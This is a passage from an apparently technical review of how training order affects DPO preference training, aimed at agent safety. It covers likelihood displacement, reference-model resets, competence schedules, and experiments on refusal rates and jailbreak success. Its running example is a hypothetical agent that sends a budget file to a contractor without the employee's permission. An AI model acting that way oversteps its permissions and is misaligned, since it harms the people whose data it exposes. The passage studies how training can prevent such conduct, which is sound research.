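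The pair with C therefore has a high weight but a short direction vector. Suppose C has 20 differing tokens and A has 400, and each token contributes a vector of similar length. If these vectors all point the same way, A's direction vector is 20 times as long as C's, which reduces C's 25-fold advantage in weight to a factor of 1.25. If they point in unrelated directions, length grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so A's direction vector is about 4.5 times as long and the factor is 5.6. Real gradients probably fall between these cases, so the weight alone exaggerates how far mixed training shifts towards near misses. However, nearly all of the signal from C concerns the decision that matters, while much of the signal from A concerns harmless differences in wording.

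The cancellation also limits what the model can learn from C. Both trajectories check the mailing list, so this pair does nothing to make checking more likely. B's pair does, because only its chosen trajectory contains the check. DPO can still train the model on C before B, because it uses stored trajectories and the history in C already contains the opened list. The model can therefore learn to ask about the contractor before it learns to check the list. The order would matter more if the agent generated its own trajectories during training, since it would then reach C's decision only after it had started to check.

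### When the safe trajectory also loses probability

The DPO loss falls as the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected trajectories grows, even if both trajectories become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the rejected trajectory by 25 and that of the chosen trajectory by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1\times(25-5)=2$ and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, yet the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen trajectory. This side effect, in which the probability of the chosen trajectory falls along with that of the rejected one, is called *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability must go to other outputs, which is harmless if they are paraphrases of the safe trajectory and dangerous if they are unsafe.

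Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed in a very small setting that preference training can have a dangerous effect, raising the probability of answers opposite in meaning to the chosen one. They trained three language models on one prompt at a time, with a single word as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability towards "No" and "Never".

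The last layer of a language model suggests why similar answers cause this. The model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector $W$. Training on a pair of single tokens pushes the hidden vector along $W_{+}-W_{-}$. The scores of the chosen token and of any other token $z$ then change in proportion to

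$$
\text{chosen: } \lVert W_{+}\rVert^2-\langle W_{+},W_{-}\rangle, \qquad \text{other: } \langle W_z,\,W_{+}-W_{-}\rangle .
$$

If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, the chosen token gains little, and a third token can gain more, which reduces the chosen token's probability. For example, "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of that meaning.

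For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that the similarity of the hidden vectors also matters. They summarise it in the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score,

$$
\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{+}_{k},\ \sum_{k} h^{-}_{k}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_{k} h^{+}_{k}\Big\rVert^2 ,
$$

where $h^{+}_k$ and $h^{-}_k$ are the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of each response. A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable and follows a single pair through infinitely small steps, so it needs experimental support. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 chat pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more the chosen responses lost probability, and in the sets with the lowest scores they gained.

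They then tested the effect on refusals. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, a model wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each one a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferable. The starting models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of prompts, and in those cases a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

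Refusal rates dropped even though the training sets also contained clearer pairs, with one refusal and one compliant answer. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* uses a related remedy, switching to supervised fine-tuning for its hardest pairs.

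Near misses are not necessarily dangerous. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, edit distance, which counts how many tokens differ, did not predict displacement, and pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of the same type. C shares most of its text with the corrected trajectory, but its last decision is to send the file instead of asking the employee for permission. A pair might be riskier if the rejected agent also asked for permission but forgot to mention the contractor. Training against that question could make all questions less likely and sending the file more likely. The chat experiments don't show how often this would happen in agents.

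Length may add to the risk. Hidden vectors from the same model nearly always have positive inner products, so the unadjusted CHES score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. When the safe agent stops to ask and the unsafe agent finishes the job, the rejected trajectory is often the longer one.

Displacement is mainly a reason to avoid ending training on the hardest pairs alone. If those pairs also have high CHES scores, nothing in the last phase reliably raises the likelihood of the safe trajectories again. Razin and colleagues did not vary the order, so this is an inference from their results.

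### Noise in the gradient

The most explicit theoretical case for a curriculum comes from *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* and concerns the noise in each update. A batch contains only a few pairs, so its gradient varies with the pairs that happen to be in it. If the weight $w$ and the direction $g$ are independent across pairs, the variance that one random pair contributes, leaving out the constant $\beta$, is

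$$
\mathrm{Var}[w\,g] = \mathbb{E}[w]^2\;\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathrm{Var}[g]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]\;\mathrm{Var}[w],
$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances of all components of $g$. The paper attributes the first term mainly to complex prompts, on which the model's probabilities are unreliable, and the second to pairs whose two responses are similar in quality. It concludes that a curriculum should start with simple prompts and clear preferences, because sorting by only one of the two leaves the other source of noise in place.

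This argument relies on strong assumptions. The paper assumes that prompt complexity and the quality gap are independent, which is plausible given their low correlation, and infers that $w$ and $g$ are approximately independent. This inference is weaker than it looks, because $w$ and $g$ come from the same pair and the same model, and past updates along $g$ changed $w$. The paper estimates that the terms it neglects make up less than 8% of the variance. Its formal result is only a lower bound on the variance, and lowering that bound does not guarantee that the variance falls.

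The explanation of the second term is also doubtful. According to the paper, similar responses keep the margin fluctuating near zero, which makes the weight swing between values near 0 and 1. But for margins between −0.2 and 0.2, the weight stays between 0.45 and 0.55. At the start of training, when a curriculum is supposed to reduce the second term, every weight is exactly 0.5 and the term is already zero.

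The measurements on UltraFeedback are hard to interpret. Gradient variance was about 3 times as high for complex prompts as for simple ones, as expected. It was also 1.7 to 2 times as high for the group labelled high distinguishability as for the group labelled low. If the labels are read literally, clearer pairs had noisier gradients, which contradicts the argument. The results fit the argument if "high" refers to the difficulty rank, since the paper elsewhere gives high ranks to less distinguishable pairs.

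A less noisy gradient does not necessarily give a better update. The gradient of a random batch is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient on the full data set. A batch of easy pairs may give a steadier estimate, but only of the gradient on the easy pairs. If that gradient points in a different direction from the gradient on the near misses, the steadier updates move the model more reliably in the easy pairs' direction.

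### Resetting the reference model

Many staged curricula include a *reference update*, which replaces the reference model with the current model between stages. The two models are then identical, so every margin returns to 0 and every weight to 0.5. The update doesn't change the current model's parameters, so the model keeps what it has learned. But if a pair that had reached a margin of 4 is still in the training set, its weight is now 28 times what it was before the update.

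In a curriculum that drops old pairs after each stage, the reset changes the weights of the pairs still to come. If training on A has already raised C's margin to 1, the reset raises C's weight from 0.27 to 0.5. If training on A has instead lowered C's margin to −1, the reset lowers C's weight from 0.73 to 0.5, and the damaged preference becomes DPO's new starting point.

Resets also let the model move further from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the problem of maximising a reward $r$ while paying a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for departing from the reference model. The best solution has the form

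$$
\pi^{*}(\tau\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,\tau)/\beta\big).
$$

If the developer uses this solution as the next reference and solves the same problem again, the solution is multiplied by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. After three rounds the exponent is $3r/\beta$, as if the developer had trained once with a $\beta$ of 0.033 instead of 0.1. A real curriculum uses different pairs at each stage, so its exponent is a sum of different rewards, but after the first stage the penalty still doesn't measure distance from the original model.

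By the earlier formula for a single pair, one uninterrupted run of 25.2 units of $kt$ brings the pair to a margin of about 3.1. If the developer splits the same run into three equal parts and resets the reference between them, the pair gains 2 in each part and ends 6 above where it started. The resets nearly double the total shift without changing the training time or the order of the pairs.

This makes staged experiments harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues report that their staged curriculum separates safe from unsafe responses about 2.5 times as widely as standard DPO, with jumps at the stage boundaries. They see the jumps as a sign that each new level of difficulty supplies a fresh training signal. But a reset should produce similar jumps even with unsorted pairs, because it restores every weight to 0.5. None of the five methods they compare combines resets with a fully random order,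 so their experiment can't separate the two causes.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* resets the reference model when the current model's estimated divergence from it exceeds a threshold, rather than at stage boundaries. This avoids the very large log-ratios that build up against an old reference, but a model that changes faster also gets more resets, which let it drift further.

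### How a competence schedule divides the training

A *competence schedule* is a rule that widens the pool of eligible pairs from the easiest to all as training proceeds. The widely used square-root version comes from *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019):

$$
c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}\,.
$$

At step $t$ of $T$, the pool contains the easiest fraction $c(t)$ of the pairs. The starting value $c_0$ is small, 0.01 in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. The square root makes the pool grow quickly at first and slowly later, so the model trains on each new group of harder examples for some time before the next group is added.

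The schedule also changes how often the model sees each pair. Give every pair a difficulty rank $d$ from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and take $c_0$ as zero. The pair becomes eligible when $\sqrt{t/T}=d$, which is at $t/T=d^2$. From then on it competes only with the other pairs in the pool. If the sampler draws uniformly from a pool that holds a fraction $\sqrt{t/T}$ of the data, it picks any given eligible pair $1/\sqrt{t/T}$ times as often as it would from the full set. Writing $s$ for $t/T$ and adding this up over the rest of training gives

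$$
\text{relative exposure}(d)=\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}}=2(1-d).
$$

The average over all pairs is 1, as it should be.

| Difficulty rank $d$ | Becomes eligible after | Exposure relative to average | Expected views in 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% of training | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.0 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The easier half of the data receives 75% of the draws and the hardest tenth receives 1%. With independent draws, a run as long as five epochs would leave out about 63% of the pairs in the hardest tenth. If the difficulty score has put the near misses there, the schedule nearly removes them from training. The schedule works against the DPO weight, which gives poorly learned pairs more influence whenever they appear in a batch.

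All these figures depend on uniform sampling. Kumar and colleagues' published algorithm draws each batch from the eligible pool but doesn't specify the probabilities, so confirming the exact exposures would require checking their released code. A sampler that prioritized unseen pairs would reduce the imbalance. The imbalance can also be smaller in the 2019 method, because there $T$ is the length of the curriculum phase and training can continue on the full data afterwards. If the curriculum takes up the first half of training, the relative exposure becomes $1.5-d$, and even the hardest pair gets half the average exposure.

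Kumar and colleagues' full method spreads out the imbalance by running the schedule separately inside each of its three buckets. The hardest third of the data then gets a third of the training steps, up from a ninth under a single schedule. The model rarely trains on the hardest pairs within each bucket, including some that are easy relative to the whole data set.

A competence schedule may therefore work well because the model sees the easy pairs first, or because it sees fewer hard pairs, some of them mislabelled or prone to displacement. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could draw each pair as often as the schedule does but in random order.

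### What the mathematics leaves open

The gradient formula shows how one pair affects another, and this is where an effect of order would have to come from. If the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ on pair $i$, the margin of pair $j$ changes by approximately

$$
\Delta\mu_j \approx \eta\,\beta^2\, w_i\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle .
$$

Early training on A also lowers the loss on C if the inner product $\langle g_A,g_C\rangle$ is positive, and raises it if the product is negative. The value depends on whether the model learns from A to check who can open a file or only to avoid public links. It can't be computed from the loss formula alone, because it also depends on the model and the text of the trajectories.

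With plain gradient steps, swapping two neighbouring updates, $i$ and $j$, barely changes the resulting parameters, and the difference shrinks with $\eta^2$. A curriculum can have a large effect only because it shifts thousands of updates in the same direction, and a small-step approximation is of little use for predicting their combined result. Different training orders also may not eventually reach the same endpoint. When a model can separate all its pairs, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so training has no natural stopping point and the final model depends on the path taken and on when the developer stops.

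A developer could estimate the inner products before choosing an order by computing gradients for a sample of blatant violations and a sample of near misses. Strongly positive values would suggest that the easy pairs prepare the model for the hard ones. But the gradients change as the model learns, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement during training. It would still cover only margins on stored trajectories, not what the agent does when it chooses its own steps.

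## Experiments on order in general preference training

An experiment can measure the combined effect of thousands of updates, which the gradient formula can't predict. Most published experiments on training order with DPO use helpfulness data, where each pair contains two chat responses and the better one is marked as chosen. In several of them, models trained on clear preferences first and ambiguous ones later gave better answers than models trained on shuffled pairs.

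However, a curriculum usually changes more than the order. It may also update the reference model between stages, restart the optimizer, or show easy pairs more often than hard ones. Three controls help separate these effects. Running the curriculum backwards tests whether the direction matters. Filling the stages with random pairs while keeping the same reference updates tests whether staging alone produces the gain. Showing every pair equally often in each arm tests whether the gain comes from training more on some pairs than on others.

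### Growing the training set without sorting it

Before DPO existed, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings on standard machine-learning benchmarks. Some runs started with easy examples and gradually added harder ones, while others started with the hardest. A third group enlarged the training set in the same way but added examples in random order. Random order worked as well as sorted order or better, so any benefit seemed to come from starting with a small training set and enlarging it.

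They found that easy-to-hard order, unlike hard-to-easy order, did help when training time was short or the data were noisy. Preference training often meets both conditions. The DPO experiments on chat models below make only one to three passes through the data, and preference labels contain many mistakes. Easy-to-hard order could therefore still help in DPO, despite the general null result.

### Ranked pairs and reference updates

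Pattnaik and colleagues tested a curriculum on 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, forming three pairs from the four ranked answers to each prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on the easiest pairs, then the medium ones, then the hardest, and replaced the reference model after each stage. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. On the other test sets, it compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model to produce a win rate.

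| Training data and schedule | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest pairs only | 7.08 | 93.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| All pairs, shuffled | 6.91 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| All pairs, easy to hard in stages, fixed reference | 6.94 | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| All pairs, easy to hard in stages, updated reference | 7.43 | 90.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

Sorting the pairs from easy to hard with a fixed reference model barely changed the MT-Bench score, which varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between repeated runs. It raised the win rate by 6.9 points on WizardLM and 3.9 points on UltraFeedback. Updating the reference model as well added 0.49 on MT-Bench and about 5 points on each of the other tests. With the reference model fixed, sorting was no better overall than training on the easiest pairs alone. Compared with that baseline, adding the harder pairs in random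 order made the model worse on all four tests. Putting them last recovered all of the loss on UltraFeedback and most of it on WizardLM, but little on MT-Bench or Vicuna.

The reference updates mattered even more in a second experiment, which used a Mistral model and human rankings from OpenAssistant. Sorting raised the WizardLM win rate from 65.2% to 68.0%, and updating the reference raised it to 81.8%. The MT-Bench score fell from 5.44 to 5.36 with sorting and rose to 5.71 with the updates.

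One further UltraFeedback run is hard to interpret because the paper describes it as sorted from easy to hard in the methods section but as randomly batched in the results section. The run trained on all three sets of pairs without interruption, using a fixed reference, and had lower win rates than the shuffled run on all three tests. If it was sorted, sorting helped only when each stage was a separate training run. Separate runs normally restart the learning-rate schedule, so the hardest pairs would have received larger updates than they do at the end of one long run. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of curriculum research, in which experiments rarely separate the order of the data from the state of the optimizer.

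The amount of training may also have differed. The shuffled run made three passes through all the pairs, while the paper describes the staged runs as using one set of pairs per epoch. If each stage lasted a single epoch, the shuffled run used each pair three times as often.

Pattnaik and colleagues ran the curriculum in reverse on a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model. The reversed version scored 6.98 on MT-Bench, against 7.05 for the normal order. It won 70.6% of WizardLM comparisons instead of 76.1%, and 75.6% of Vicuna comparisons instead of 80.6%. The win-rate gaps are about 12 of WizardLM's 218 questions and 4 of Vicuna's 80, so they suggest that direction matters but don't settle it. The reversed version performed much like a model trained on the easiest pairs alone. Pattnaik and colleagues did not report the remaining comparison, which would use random pairs in each stage and update the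 reference model between stages.

*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, an early application to image generators, does not update the reference model. Its method, Curriculum DPO, starts with the pairs of images furthest apart in quality and adds closer pairs in four stages. All pairs are in use after the first 1,600 of 10,000 training steps, so this is a curriculum in the 2009 sense that ends as mixed training. With the same number of steps, it beat ordinary DPO for both image models on text alignment, visual appeal and predicted human preference. Some gains were small, such as the rise in Stable Diffusion's preference score from 0.2827 to 0.2856. If the five difficulty groups were equal in size, the model would train on the easiest group about 1.5 times as often as on the hardest. The main experiments don't test a reversed order or a training set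 that grows at random, which accounted for the benefit in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

### Two kinds of difficulty at once

Better evidence that order itself matters comes from *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, which includes random stages as a control. It divides about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs into a three-by-three grid, by the complexity of the prompt and by the clarity of the preference. Training then moves through the nine cells one at a time, and each stage repeats a small sample from the previous cell. All four fixed paths start with simple prompts and clear preferences and end with complex prompts and ambiguous preferences:

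- The complexity-first path covers all three levels of clarity for simple prompts, then does the same for medium and complex prompts.
- The clarity-first path covers all three levels of complexity for clear preferences before it moves to less clear ones.
- The two diagonal paths add up a cell's ranks on both axes and start with the lowest sums. When two cells tie, one path takes the simpler prompts first and the other takes the clearer preferences first.

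A fifth version is self-paced. After each stage, it measures the loss on held-out pairs from each unused cell and moves to the cell where the loss has fallen most. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over five random seeds. Arena-Hard is a set of demanding user queries, and AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, correcting for length.

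| Schedule | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Nine stages of random pairs | 8.08 | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Sorted by prompt complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Sorted by clarity only | 8.28 | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| Complexity-first path | 8.35 | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Clarity-first path | 8.32 | 38.8% | 32.6% |
| Diagonal, simpler prompts first | 8.42 | 40.5% | 34.2% |
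| Diagonal, clearer preferences first | 8.48 | 41.2% | 35.1% |
| Self-paced | 8.52 | 41.8% | 35.6% |

The random stages used the same rule for updating the reference model but still did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so staging and reference updates gave no benefit here without sorted pairs. This complicates Pattnaik and colleagues' result, in which the updates produced much of the gain. Updating the reference may help mainly when the pairs are sorted, which would fit both experiments.

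The gains from sorting were large compared with the variation between seeds, which was about one point on Arena-Hard. Sorting also helped a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on OpenAssistant, where the random stages scored 29.5% on Arena-Hard, sorting by clarity 33.2%, and the better diagonal path 36.2%. The self-paced version improved little on the best fixed path on either data set. On UltraFeedback it produced much the same order as that path, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two.

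Clarity is the axis that best matches how obvious a violation is. Sorting by clarity alone raised the Arena-Hard result by 4 points over random stages, while sorting by complexity alone raised it by 1.4 points. But the complexity-first path, which reaches ambiguous preferences in its third stage and returns to clear ones twice, did as well as the clarity-first path. A strict progression from clear to ambiguous preferences across the whole run therefore does not seem necessary.

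The diagonal curriculum also lost less than ordinary DPO when the experimenters flipped 20% of the labels. Its MT-Bench score fell by 0.30, compared with 0.47 for ordinary DPO, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that curricula help with noisy data. Halving the data set made less difference, widening the curriculum's lead from 0.33 to 0.37.

The paper reports no results for a reversed order, so going from ambiguous to clear might also beat random stages. It also appears to have tuned its settings on the sorted method, using the same benchmarks it reports, so the random stages might have done better with settings of their own. Changing the threshold for reference updates moved the diagonal path's Arena-Hard result between 39.2% and 41.2%, a range almost as wide as its lead over sorting by clarity alone.

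With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary DPO reached 48.5% on Arena-Hard, sorting by clarity 50.8%, and the diagonal path 53.2%. The diagonal path's lead over ordinary DPO was 4.7 points, compared with 6.0 for the smaller model. The paper describes the larger model's gains as slightly larger because it labels relative improvements as absolute ones. The larger model has no random-stage control, so the effect of sorting can't be separated from that of the rest of the procedure.

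### Whether to train on the hardest pairs at all

Sorting pairs from easy to hard puts the most ambiguous ones at the end of training. Gao, Li and colleagues found that leaving those pairs out may work better. They trained four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two data sets, with three seeds and one pass through the data. Some runs used all the pairs in random order, some used all the pairs sorted by validation loss, and some used only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order.

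The sorted runs improved during training on the easier pairs and then declined when training reached the difficult ones. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs. In these experiments, including those pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

Forgetting could explain the decline, since the later batches in a sorted run contain no easy pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues tested this by filling part of every batch with randomly chosen pairs, but neither this nor changing the learning rate helped. They tried both remedies on one 7-billion-parameter model and one small data set. The random pairs also came from the whole data set, so they added some difficult pairs to early batches as well as easy pairs to later ones.

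They attribute the problem to the model's capacity. When they compared three sizes of Qwen model, the 3-billion-parameter version performed best after training on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter version after training on the easiest 81%. Their method, Selective DPO, drops the pairs that are too hard and trains on the rest from easy to hard. It beat ordinary DPO by 9 to 16% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

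*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* keeps the hard pairs but trains on them differently. Across three difficulty tiers, DPO worked less well for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the rating gap narrowed, which supports Gao, Li and colleagues on the basic problem. Sorting the full data set from large gaps to small ones gave better results than random order, though the paper shows this in a chart without printed values.

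Its method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the sorted pairs with larger rating gaps. It then switches to supervised training on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. To isolate the effect of this switch, the experimenters ran the same sorted DPO phase and then either continued with DPO on the hard pairs, stopped, or switched to supervised training. Switching gave the best length-adjusted win rate and lowered the unadjusted rate only slightly.

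On AlpacaEval 2, MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4%, against 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO. On Arena-Hard, it did worse than ordinary DPO, with 16.6% against 20.4%. The ordinary DPO model came from another project with its own training settings, so these comparisons do not isolate the new method's effect as well as the three-way test does.

The method is also sensitive to which pairs receive supervised training. Extending this training from roughly the hardest tenth of the data to half lowered the length-adjusted win rate to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO. Swapping the hardest tenth with the next hardest tenth lowered the rate from 14.4% to 8.7%, which removed the method's whole advantage over ordinary DPO on that measure. The paper presents this second result as evidence of robustness because it is still comparable with the baselines.

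The two papers agree that DPO gains little from the hardest pairs but disagree about what to do with them, partly because they count different numbers of pairs as hard. Gao, Li and colleagues drop up to half of the data, while MixDPO treats about a tenth of it differently. Gao, Li and colleagues also found Selective DPO clearly better than ordinary DPO, but in the MixDPO experiments with an instruction-tuned Llama model, it reached only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. The training settings therefore probably matter about as much as the choice of method.

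### Null results in other kinds of training

Well-controlled experiments outside preference data have found no effect of order. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, for example by the number of inference steps a solution needs. They compared uniform sampling with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same number of updates for each, and tested the models on harder problems than any in training.

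No schedule was consistently better with either supervised training or reinforcement learning. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on problems of one to five steps and then tested on problems of eleven steps or more. It solved 3% of the longer problems before training, 27% after uniform sampling and 28% after the easy-to-hard curriculum. The models' answers were also about the same length under every schedule.

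These problems have exact answers, so the experiment has none of the noisy labels that gave curricula an advantage in Wu and colleagues' work. It also contains nothing like a preference between two similar responses. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that order might affect how fast a model learns even if it doesn't affect the final result.

*mR3* (2025) trains language models to judge answers and compares six ways of ordering the training examples: random, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy, and three schedules that begin with English examples. Easy-to-hard order did best on the validation set of HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. One of the six would come first even if order made no difference, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that easy-to-hard order helps.

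Experiments on pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns from general text, show that the order of training data can improve some abilities and harm others. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), one curriculum improved accuracy on a type of question by about 9 points over random order, and another reduced accuracy on a type of comparison by about 14 points. The gain was largest in the smallest models and absent in the largest, at 410 million parameters. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) similarly found that moving from simple to complex text helped a model of 124 million parameters but not larger ones.

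In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), selecting the data and ordering them both improved results, whereas in Gao, Li and colleagues' preference experiments selection explained nearly all of the benefit. The paper used a similar comparison. It took the data that a curriculum had used up to its best point, shuffled them and trained again. Training on this shuffled subset beat training on all the data in random order, but training on the subset in sorted order did better still.

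These conflicting results make the controls important. Here is what each main experiment on preferences or post-training compared.

| Experiment | Reversed order | Random pairs in a matching schedule | Equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnaik and colleagues | Yes, on one model | No | Unclear |
| *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* | No | No | No, easy pairs appear more often |
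| *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* | No | Yes, with reference updates | Nearly |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | No | Yes, with a fixed reference | Yes, for sorted and random runs on all pairs |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | No | Yes, with a fixed reference | Yes, for sorted and random DPO |
| Mordig and colleagues | Yes | Yes, no preference pairs | Same number of updates |
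| *mR3* | Yes | Yes, no stages | Same data set |

None of the DPO experiments has all three controls. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) uses a design for mathematical training that could be adapted to DPO. For each difficulty score, models train on the same data in random, forward and reversed order, with the same objective, budget and optimization procedure. A DPO version would also need the same reference-model updates in every arm.

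### From helpfulness to safety

The results on helpfulness show how DPO handles clear and ambiguous pairs, and this should partly carry over to safety data. They show much less about how harmful it is to learn the ambiguous pairs badly. Two answers to a cooking question might be rated 8.0 and 8.5 because one has a friendlier tone, and a model that never learns this preference is hardly worse. The corrected trajectory and the near miss C, in which the agent emails the budget with a warning, may also have similar ratings, but in C the contractor receives the file.

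Dropping hard pairs is therefore riskier in safety training. If a filter removes C, the chat benchmark may improve while the agent keeps making C's mistake. Gao, Li and colleagues' result on model size suggests that a larger model could learn from more of the near misses, but they tested no model above 14 billion parameters and measured only answer quality.

Average win rates can hide this kind of loss, because a rare, serious failure has little effect on the average. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* breaks its results down by difficulty. The diagonal curriculum beat ordinary DPO by 4.2 points in the easiest cell and by 12.8 in the hardest, which combines complex prompts with close preferences. Its gains therefore didn't come from neglecting hard cases, but better answers to those cases don't necessarily mean fewer unsafe acts.

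Label reliability could also change the result. Part of the benefit of a curriculum on helpfulness data may come from postponing doubtful labels. Agent developers can often check a label against the environment, for example by looking at who received a file. If they checked near misses this way, they would have fewer doubtful labels to postpone and perhaps less reason to sort the examples.

Supervised training on the chosen response is easier to justify for safety, because the corrected trajectory is worth imitating however small the gap between it and the rejected one. In the budget example, it would teach the agent to ask the employee before sending the file. But it would not use C, so the agent would get no direct signal that sending the file with a warning is wrong.

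Pattnaik and colleagues provide one small piece of evidence that a curriculum on general preference data may also improve safety. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, their curriculum-trained Zephyr model had a 69.0% win rate against the starting model, compared with 59.4% for a model trained with DPO on the easiest pairs alone. But the curriculum model also trained on three times as many distinct pairs, and its reference model was updated during training, so the difference could come from the ordering, the extra pairs or the reference updates.

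## Experiments on order in safety training for chat models

Kumar and colleagues used five versions of DPO, which present the same safety pairs in different ways, to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Their full curriculum cut the rate of harmful answers by more than half compared with shuffled training, but it also updated the reference model and changed how often the model saw each pair. Changing only the order achieved less than a third of that improvement.

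### Five versions of DPO on the same pairs

The cleaned data set has 10,931 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to the same request. The experiment used about 7,400 pairs for training, 1,093 for validation and 2,185 for testing. The three models were versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the safety training. Before DPO, these versions gave harmful answers to about 85% of the benchmark prompts (an average of the published rates), so almost all their later refusals came from this experiment's training.

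Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs by their embedding margin, which is high when the model's own answer already resembles the safe response. They then compared these methods:

| Method | How it presents the pairs | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | Fixed |
| Sequential | From easiest to hardest | Fixed |
| Sqrt-Competence | Random draws from a pool that grows from the easiest pairs to all | Fixed |
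| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, easiest first, with shuffled pairs in each | Updated between buckets |
| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, easiest first, with a growing pool in each | Updated between buckets |

Staged-Competence is their own proposal. Curri-DPO is the staged method that Pattnaik and colleagues developed for helpfulness data.

The staged methods trained for five epochs on each third of the data, and the others trained for five epochs on all of it, so each method made about 1,150 updates of 32 pairs. The exception was Staged-Competence on the Yi model, which trained for four epochs per stage because a fifth slightly lowered the quality of the model's answers. It therefore made 20% fewer updates than the other methods, but it was also the only one whose number of epochs was adjusted.

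All runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The other settings were the same for every method, and each method ran with three random seeds.

### Fewer harmful answers, at a small cost

The main test used three collections of harmful requests, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. Types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts account for 39% of the test prompts, and a simple classifier could tell the two sets of prompts apart almost perfectly. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from differences in wording and style.

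Averaged over models and seeds, 23.5% of answers were harmful after standard DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. Staged-Competence had the lowest rate for every combination of model and benchmark. Kumar and colleagues also tried five jailbreak attacks, which try to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The attacks' average success rate was 37.4% after standard DPO and 20.9% after Staged-Competence. The rate was lower with Staged-Competence for every model under every attack, although in one case, on the Llama model, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other. Three of the attacks used only 40 requests each, so their individual results are rough.

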